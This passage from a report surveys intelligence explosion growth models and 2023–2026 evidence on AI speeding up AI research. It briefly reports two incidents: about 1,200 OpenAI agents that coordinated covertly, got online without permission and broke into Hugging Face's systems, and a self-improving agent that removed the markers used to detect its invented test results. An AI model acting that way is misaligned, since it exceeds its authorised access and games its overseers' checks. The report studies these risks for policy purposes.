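The growth rate doubles after one year and reaches ten times its starting value after 1.8 years, when the software is 100 times better than at the start. It reaches 100 times its starting value about a week before the end of the second year, when the equation reaches infinity. The next table compares this case with two others that start at the same growth rate.

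| λ − β | Returns to research effort | Growth rate after t years | Time until software is 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | r above 1 | 1/(1 − t/2) | 1.8 years |
| 0 | r = 1 | 1 | 4.6 years |
| −0.5 | r below 1 | 1/(1 + t/2) | 18 years |

A value of r below 1 rules out an explosion but still allows a great deal of progress, because the software keeps improving for as long as the equation holds.

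The ratio also does not determine how fast growth accelerates. An r of 2 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.5, as in the example, or from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2. In the second case λ − β is 0.2 rather than 0.5, so growth takes 4.5 years instead of 1.8 to become ten times faster.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in a paper for Forethought that full automation of AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion. They compared how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI with how quickly research effort had grown, and estimated values of r between 1 and 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a similar model with computing power held constant, and added a limit on how far software can improve, which the standard equation lacks.

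The best-known estimates since then come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied three fields of AI and measured research labour in each field by counting the people who had published papers in it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The table also draws on a comparison by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which includes an earlier estimate for chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

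| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

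Most central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. Only the range for language models, the field that matters most, lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill considered the data weak and the model flawed, and called for experiments instead of further analysis of old data.

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how fast an explosion would be. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months, and the equation reaches infinity two months later.

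The average of 1.40 for λ is suspiciously high, because duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by more than two and a half. If λ is 1 and the ratio r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The forecast is therefore not very sensitive to this problem, provided that r is about 1.4.

The larger worry is that the estimate of r is too high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Some inventions help only when companies can also train much larger models. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs of language model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. If chips had stayed at their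 2012 level, most of that progress would have helped little. The 2.6-fold figure may understate future gains, because companies now have very large computers on which such inventions do help.

Other errors go in the opposite direction. Most estimates count only improvements to the main training run, not later training or better tools around the model. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, though one exceptional scientist may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Economists have tested the equation mostly on technologies that improved by a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether it holds at the speeds of an intelligence explosion.

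### Whether chips would hold research back

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. A promising new training method may fail in practice, and researchers usually find out by training a model with it. If AI companies had millions of artificial researchers but no additional chips, most of these researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

A common way to model this is

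speed of progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour and C is the computing power for experiments, both relative to today. The more negative ρ is, the less one can make up for a shortage of the other. If labour becomes unlimited while C stays at 1, the speed can rise at most to (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this is 32, close to the figure of about 30 that Davidson gives in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Progress 30 times faster than today's would still fit a year's work into twelve days.

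The limit is extremely sensitive to ρ. It is about 1,000 for ρ = −0.1, but only 4 for ρ = −0.5 and 2 for ρ = −1. Epoch AI, quoted by Davidson, wrote that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas depend on each other. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu later tried to measure this, and Tadepalli reports that their estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution.

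History gives some reason to doubt a tight limit. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude since the early days of machine learning, and research did not stall for lack of computing power or researchers. If the two were strict complements, adding more of one should have become nearly useless at some point. This argument is weaker if only experiments close to the size of the leading models are informative. Those models have grown along with the total supply of computing power, so the number of such experiments that a company could run would have changed much less.

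Whether better software can relieve the shortage also depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a company has enough computing power to run 100 tests, each using a hundredth of what it takes to train its leading model. If better software halves the computing power needed for all training, the company can run 200 such tests. But it will probably also use the improvement to build a leading model that would previously have taken twice the computing power to train. If a test must be a hundredth the scale of that model to be informative, each test must grow too, and the company can again run only 100.

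Chan and colleagues conclude that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI systems might learn to do this better. But some methods work at small scale and fail at large scale, and a company would discover this only by paying for the large experiment.

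### Efficiency and capability

Another weakness of the standard model is that it lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined this weakness in October 2026.

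Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. An explosion requires both to grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, as Aghion and colleagues had argued. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of artificial labour over more and more tasks.

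He gives each kind of progress its own version of r. The first is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The second is the number of times the limit set by the remaining human tasks doubles, calculated with the formula from the automation table above. Both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, and the lower one determines how strongly it does. Full automation is not necessary if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

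He compared efficiency, which rose about 2.5-fold a year, with research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely enough for an explosion. Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. He used METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributed 46 per cent of the growth to software. He estimated from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. These estimates give a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold for an explosion.

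Tadepalli then varied all the inputs over the range of published estimates in 200,000 simulated cases. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 per cent, only the capability condition failed in 7 per cent, and both failed in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent is a share of cases drawn from rough data, not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. No explosion occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85 per cent of cases in the fastest fifth had one.

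The estimate for capability may be too optimistic. METR's tests consist of well-defined software and research tasks, and an AI that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work. At the pace Tadepalli assumes, the human share of research would have fallen from 99 to about 35 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic's figures for work that AI completes with only high-level supervision imply a fall to 74 per cent. Using this slower rate in his formula gives a capability return just under 1. One company's figures over five months are weak evidence, but they suggest that the result for capability, like that for efficiency, may be close.

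Tadepalli leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. AI might also become much better than any person at choosing what to study, which he treats only as a gain in efficiency. This ability could make an explosion more likely than he estimates.

### How short a round can become

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small discovery immediately made the AI a better researcher. In practice, a company usually has to finish a new system before using it. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) is about how this delay affects the mathematics.

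Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. The full version of Ord's theorem is that a finite-time singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... has a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit

The gains can add up to infinity by a finite date only if the generation times have a finite total. Otherwise, only finitely many generations end before any given date, and finitely many finite gains have a finite sum. If the total time is finite, infinitely many generations end by a fixed date, and the gains become infinite as long as their sum grows without bound. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep their total finite.

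In one of Ord's examples, generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A. This produces no singularity because the times add up to infinity. In the other, the times shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds just 1/n to capability. This produces a singularity. But if the first generation takes a year in both cases, the second process needs about a hundred years to reach its singularity, while the first, starting from A = 1, reaches a capability of 620 digits in just over two years. The theorem correctly identifies which equations reach infinity, but it is not a good way to judge which process would be more dangerous.

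The theorem also changes how to read the standard model. We can see this in the example where growth becomes infinite after two years, by assuming that researchers can use their improvements only at the end of each half-year round.

| Time | Software quality with continuous improvement | Software quality with half-year rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 years | 16 | 4.3 |
| 2 years | Infinite | 8.8 |
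| 3 years | – | 72 |
| 4 years | – | About 4,100 |

The returns to research are the same in both columns. With half-year rounds, growth still accelerates and soon exceeds any ordinary exponential, but it never reaches infinity. A forecast that uses the continuous equation could therefore be years too early if new systems take months to build.

AI might shorten the rounds. Eth and Davidson considered systems that speed up the training of their successors, which could then speed it up further. Ord doubts that the fastest rounds, in which an AI redesigns only the software around a model, would achieve much, because those gains will probably run out quickly if the model stays the same.

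Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum, so he suggests that an explosion might pass through several phases. It would begin with the exponential growth that human research already produces. As AI took over the research, generations would get shorter and the growth rate would rise. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate. It would finally level off as AI approached some ceiling.

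For example, suppose each round improves an AI by 50 per cent, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If rounds could keep getting shorter without limit, the AI would become infinitely capable after ten years. If a round must take at least a month, acceleration ends after about nine years and 24 rounds, when the AI is about 17,000 times better than at the start. It then improves about 130-fold each year until it nears its limit. The lack of a singularity makes little practical difference in this case, because growth is still far too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

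If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, its growth would be super-exponential but would not reach infinity in a finite time. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

### The case made in September 2026

Chan and colleagues brought these arguments together in a paper for policymakers. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as four people who work at AI companies: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Jack Clark and Anton Korinek (also at the University of Virginia) at Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. Companies that raise money on the promise of powerful AI have a reason to make it sound imminent, although the paper recommends that governments supervise them more closely. Eth and Davidson are also authors,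 so the paper's favourable view of their approach is not independent support for it.

Chan and colleagues argue that AI could greatly expand the research workforce. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, an AI used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and that the company would stop using those computers for its customers.

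The workforce would then produce better AI and so grow further. Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had similar loops, as Sullivan pointed out about chip design in 1998. They expect this one to be stronger because each improvement speeds up a growing share of the work, while better chips never replaced the engineers. They add that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth of their current researchers. This shows that labour matters now, but not that adding researchers would help equally. In the formula for computing power above, with ρ = −1, a tenth of the researchers would cut progress to 18 per cent of its current speed, while ten times as many would less than double it.

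They examine several frictions and find the evidence preliminary and mixed. Relying mainly on Ho and Whitfill, they think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. For tasks that are hard to automate, they cite the theoretical result of Davidson and his co-authors but have no data on which tasks these will be. They also have no direct evidence on how much long training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow the process. One way around this delay is to keep improving the same model after its main training.

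Data could be another bottleneck. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check partly avoids the shortage. AI research may suit this method because an AI can test a change and measure the result. Biology and other fields that depend on slow experiments may lag.

Chan and colleagues do not think an intelligence explosion has started. They cite a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues on "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI would keep speeding up its own progress without more human researchers or chips. The gains from automation had not reached that point, but Chan and colleagues believe that newer systems are probably getting close. Extending recent trends, they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take a person several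 months.

They fear that an explosion would leave society too little time to adapt, weaken human oversight of AI and give whoever controls it overwhelming power. As evidence for the danger to oversight, they describe an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests. The agents instead coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

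Because an explosion could outpace ordinary lawmaking, they want governments to prepare for one. Their proposals include emergency plans, inspections inside AI companies, limits on how fast capabilities may increase, and international agreements that countries can verify. They also want companies to report how they divide their research budgets among people, chips for experiments, and chips that run artificial researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate r properly, and only the companies now have them.

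## What tests of self-improving AI have measured, 2023–2026

No one can yet use published data to measure r, the returns to research effort, inside an AI company. But since 2023 researchers have tested parts of the process that the growth models describe. Some let programs rewrite their own code, others timed programmers with and without AI, and in 2026 an outside group examined whether one company was improving its models faster than before. The results are mostly evidence about whether machines can match humans at designing AI, and whether such a machine can design a better designer. They are weaker evidence about whether the gains can continue and how quickly each round of improvement follows the last.

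### Programs that rewrite their own tools

Most self-improving programs rewrite the software around their language model, which developers call scaffolding, and leave the model itself unchanged. Scaffolding includes the model's instructions, its tools for reading and editing files, and the steps it follows to check an answer. An early example was the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023. They wrote a short program that uses a language model to improve code, then ran the program on itself. Over several rounds, the program got better at improving code with GPT-4, but got worse on average with the weaker GPT-3.5. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a program needs a good deal of intelligence before it can usefully work on itself.

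Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a program that tests its changes instead. The program is a coding agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it work on software by itself. In each round, it picks an earlier version of itself from an archive. That version edits its own code, and the resulting new version attempts a set of programming problems. New versions that still work join the archive even if they score lower than the versions they came from, because the descendants of a low-scoring version sometimes score very well.

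Over 80 rounds, the agent raised its best score on SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real bugs in open-source software, from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its best score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. Among other changes, the agent gave itself better ways to view and edit files, and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them.

The researchers also ran two weaker versions of the experiment. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents never did any of the improving, and the best SWE-bench score was about 39 per cent. In the other, each round built on the latest version, without an archive of earlier ones, and the best score was about 23 per cent. Feedback therefore accounts for roughly 11 of the 30 points gained. This is evidence that a program can get better at improving itself, but the archive, which the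 program could not modify, mattered more.

One version also cheated when the researchers asked the program to stop inventing results for tests it had never run. It removed the markers they used to detect invented results. Some of Eurisko's rules had exploited its scoring in much the same way forty years earlier.

Better models have since achieved more than better scaffolding did. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. This supports Ord's suspicion that redesigning the software around a model soon stops producing gains if the model stays the same.

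Later programs can change more of the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search using the results of whole lines of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools for itself while working on a problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for running its archive were fixed, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports that this brought gains in several fields. These systems come closer to what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement, although the language model that supplies the ideas stays the same.

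### Loops that reach the training of models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on the code used to train models. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each result, and the best programs become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve sped up one routine in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide.

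A large improvement to one part of training may achieve little overall. The routine ran 23 per cent faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1 per cent. That speedup cuts the routine's own running time by about 19 per cent, so the routine must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. If each new Gemini model saved another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take 69 generations. The AlphaEvolve paper calls the gains moderate and says that each cycle of feedback took months. Still, a language model had shortened the training of its successors, which self-improving scaffolding does not do.

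Anthropic gives each of its new models some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test measures how much better each generation is at one kind of research task. It doesn't create a loop of self-improvement, because every model starts from the same code. Experts have already worked on the code for real training runs, so another 52-fold speed-up there is unlikely.

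The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, suggests how such gains level off. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. They cut the record from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three minutes in January 2025, after which progress slowed greatly. In April 2026, METR sorted the contributions into those by people and those by AI agents. The contest suits this comparison because anyone can see who found each improvement, which is rarely possible inside a company.

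Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project, on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it learned from correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of this gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, with about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings. However, their method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, the scale problem that worried Chan and colleagues.

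| Test | What the AI changed | What stayed fixed | How far the gains went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | A short program for improving code | The model and the problems | A few rounds with GPT-4; a decline with GPT-3.5 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | The model, the tests and the rules of the archive | 50% on SWE-bench after 80 rounds |
| AlphaEvolve | Routines for training and scheduling | The choice of problems and the scoring | 1% off Gemini's training time |
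| Anthropic's speed test | Code that trains a small model | The goal and the correctness checks | Still rising from model to model |
| Anthropic's research agents | Hypotheses, experiments and methods | The problem and the scoring rubric | 97% of the gap, but no clean transfer to large models |

In all five cases, people supplied a score that a computer could calculate.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

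In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of the time. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

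The trial is poor evidence about 2026, because the tools have improved so much, and its participants knew their own code unusually well. Its more lasting lesson is that skilled programmers can be wrong even about whether the tools speed them up or slow them down, which matters because so much later evidence comes from asking people how much faster they feel.

METR (2026) reported in February that it had run into trouble when it tried to repeat the experiment. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people who benefited most were probably missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. In the raw results, developers from the first trial finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. METR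 thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but could not tell by how much.

METR (2026) then turned to a survey, in which respondents in May typically thought that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them three times as fast. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR doubted that the gains were this large, partly because its own staff, who study the question, reported smaller gains than others did. Even if the estimates are too high, the gap between speed and value is informative, because people use AI for many tasks that they would otherwise have skipped, and such tasks tend to be worth less.

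### What AI companies report

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent. In September it wrote over 90 per cent, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, the typical engineer merged over 45 times as much as in 2024.

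In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories on several levels. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale that Epoch AI had proposed. The scale runs from no AI to complete autonomy. At the level just below that, AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

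By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of the work fully autonomously. The rise is too large to dismiss, but a company's own model produced the ratings. Counting tasks also doesn't measure their importance, so the quarter that Claude leads might include few of the decisions that the next model depends on.

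OpenAI has published less systematic figures. In October 2025 it said that nearly all its engineers used Codex, its coding agent, and that they merged 70 per cent more sets of code changes each week. In February 2026 it said that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to debug the model's own training and manage its release. OpenAI also tests models on 20 problems that each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day. In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 2 per cent of them. Several generations of models have appeared since, but the score shows that a model could write code well and still be far from solving the problems that hold up research.

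### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Suppose an engineer spends half of a 40-hour project writing code and the other half planning, holding meetings and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 22.5 hours, so the engineer works 1.8 times as fast. If it makes the coding 45 times faster, the project takes 20.4 hours, and the engineer works just under twice as fast. The speed can't more than double, because the other 20 hours of work would remain even if coding were instant.

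If the engineer always needed the same amount of code per project, the amount of code could also at most double. Anthropic's eightfold increase therefore means that people have changed what they do. They may write code for experiments they once skipped, tidy up old problems, or accept longer programs. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. Without AI, probably nobody would have done it, so the fixes were useful but did not save Anthropic four years of research.

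Kwa (2026), writing for METR, nevertheless argued that the eightfold figure implies a substantial gain. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found that the increase more than doubles an Anthropic researcher's productivity in every standard economic model he tried. In one common model, people can partly replace other work with coding. If coding was half the job, output rises with the square root of coding speed, so an eightfold increase multiplies output by about 2.8. Others at METR disagreed. A commenter on Kwa's post objected that people can now test more product ideas but about the same share turn out to be good, so each success merely costs less.

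The assumption about quality is also doubtful. METR found in March 2026 that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's automated tests. Anthropic says that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. It also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The jump to 45 times in a single quarter makes it even harder to treat lines of code as a measure of research.

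Staff estimates are a more direct but less reliable measure. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research argued that, taken literally, the number would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in thinking and meetings. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

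METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that its model could not automate research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect on AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. The team interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on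 test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. One member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025, and the result depends on the method used. The comparison included models that Anthropic never released, which METR could date by when most of the company's employees got access.

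| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how test difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and that METR's team was not unanimous. The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's older scores understate its earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before October 2025, which would exaggerate the later change.

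METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current increase in pace, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the effects add together, progress without AI's contribution to the increase would be 1.2 times the old rate, and that contribution would make up about 40 per cent of current progress. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest, while another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them.

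Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check but said the redacted information could help competitors go faster. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

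METR's estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

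### How much faster the researchers must be

In informal October polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that such a large figure is compatible with progress having only doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

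Cotra's calculation begins with two sources of progress, better algorithms and more computing power for training. If algorithms previously supplied 60 per cent of progress and computing power 40 per cent, and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve 2.7 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double, because 0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 is about 2. Her own range is 2 to 3 times.

Progress in algorithms also depends on computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power are equally important, progress might rise with the square root of labour, so speeding it up 2 to 3 times would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now make researchers about ten times as productive to keep up the faster pace.

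The agreement with the staff's 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because every step has a wide margin and METR's trial showed that people judge their own speed badly. The calculation is more useful as a test of the chip bottleneck mentioned earlier. In the strictest version of that bottleneck, with ρ at −1, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of algorithmic progress. If algorithms are now improving well over twice as fast, mainly because of AI, that version is wrong. METR's uncertainty is too large to establish this, and Anthropic may have devoted more chips to experiments. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

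### Other explanations for the acceleration

A doubling of the pace is also not an explosion, which in the growth models requires the pace to keep increasing. If a score that used to rise by 10 points a year now rises by 20, the new trend is a steeper straight line. A year of data can hardly distinguish such a line from a curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from Anthropic's public models alone could even fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

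The pace of AI progress has roughly doubled before without much help from AI. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best scores on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It later examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The simplest good explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not say exactly how fast progress was growing. People invented reasoning models, and another such invention could speed up progress again even if AI did none of the research.

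Averages can also make growth appear to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total increased.

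In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR tried to avoid benchmarks by looking at public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. A discovery is a result that somebody wanted, so it is a better sign of progress than a line of code. But discoveries vary widely in importance, and a tool that finds thousands of small software flaws can greatly raise the count without changing the field much. The count for algorithms matters most for an intelligence explosion, because better algorithms can be used directly in the next AI.

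Meanwhile, the usual tests are becoming too easy for the newest models. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what its tests can measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A saturated test cannot measure further progress, so it could make an acceleration look smaller than it is.

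### What people still decide

Sceptics point out that people chose the goal in every experiment described so far. Anthropic accepts this, and reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

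Anthropic has tried to measure this judgement using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

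Anthropic's other answer is that great ideas are rare, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research enormously while people choose the direction. But the work left to people would then be the remaining slow task in Aghion and colleagues' model. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

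### What researchers expect

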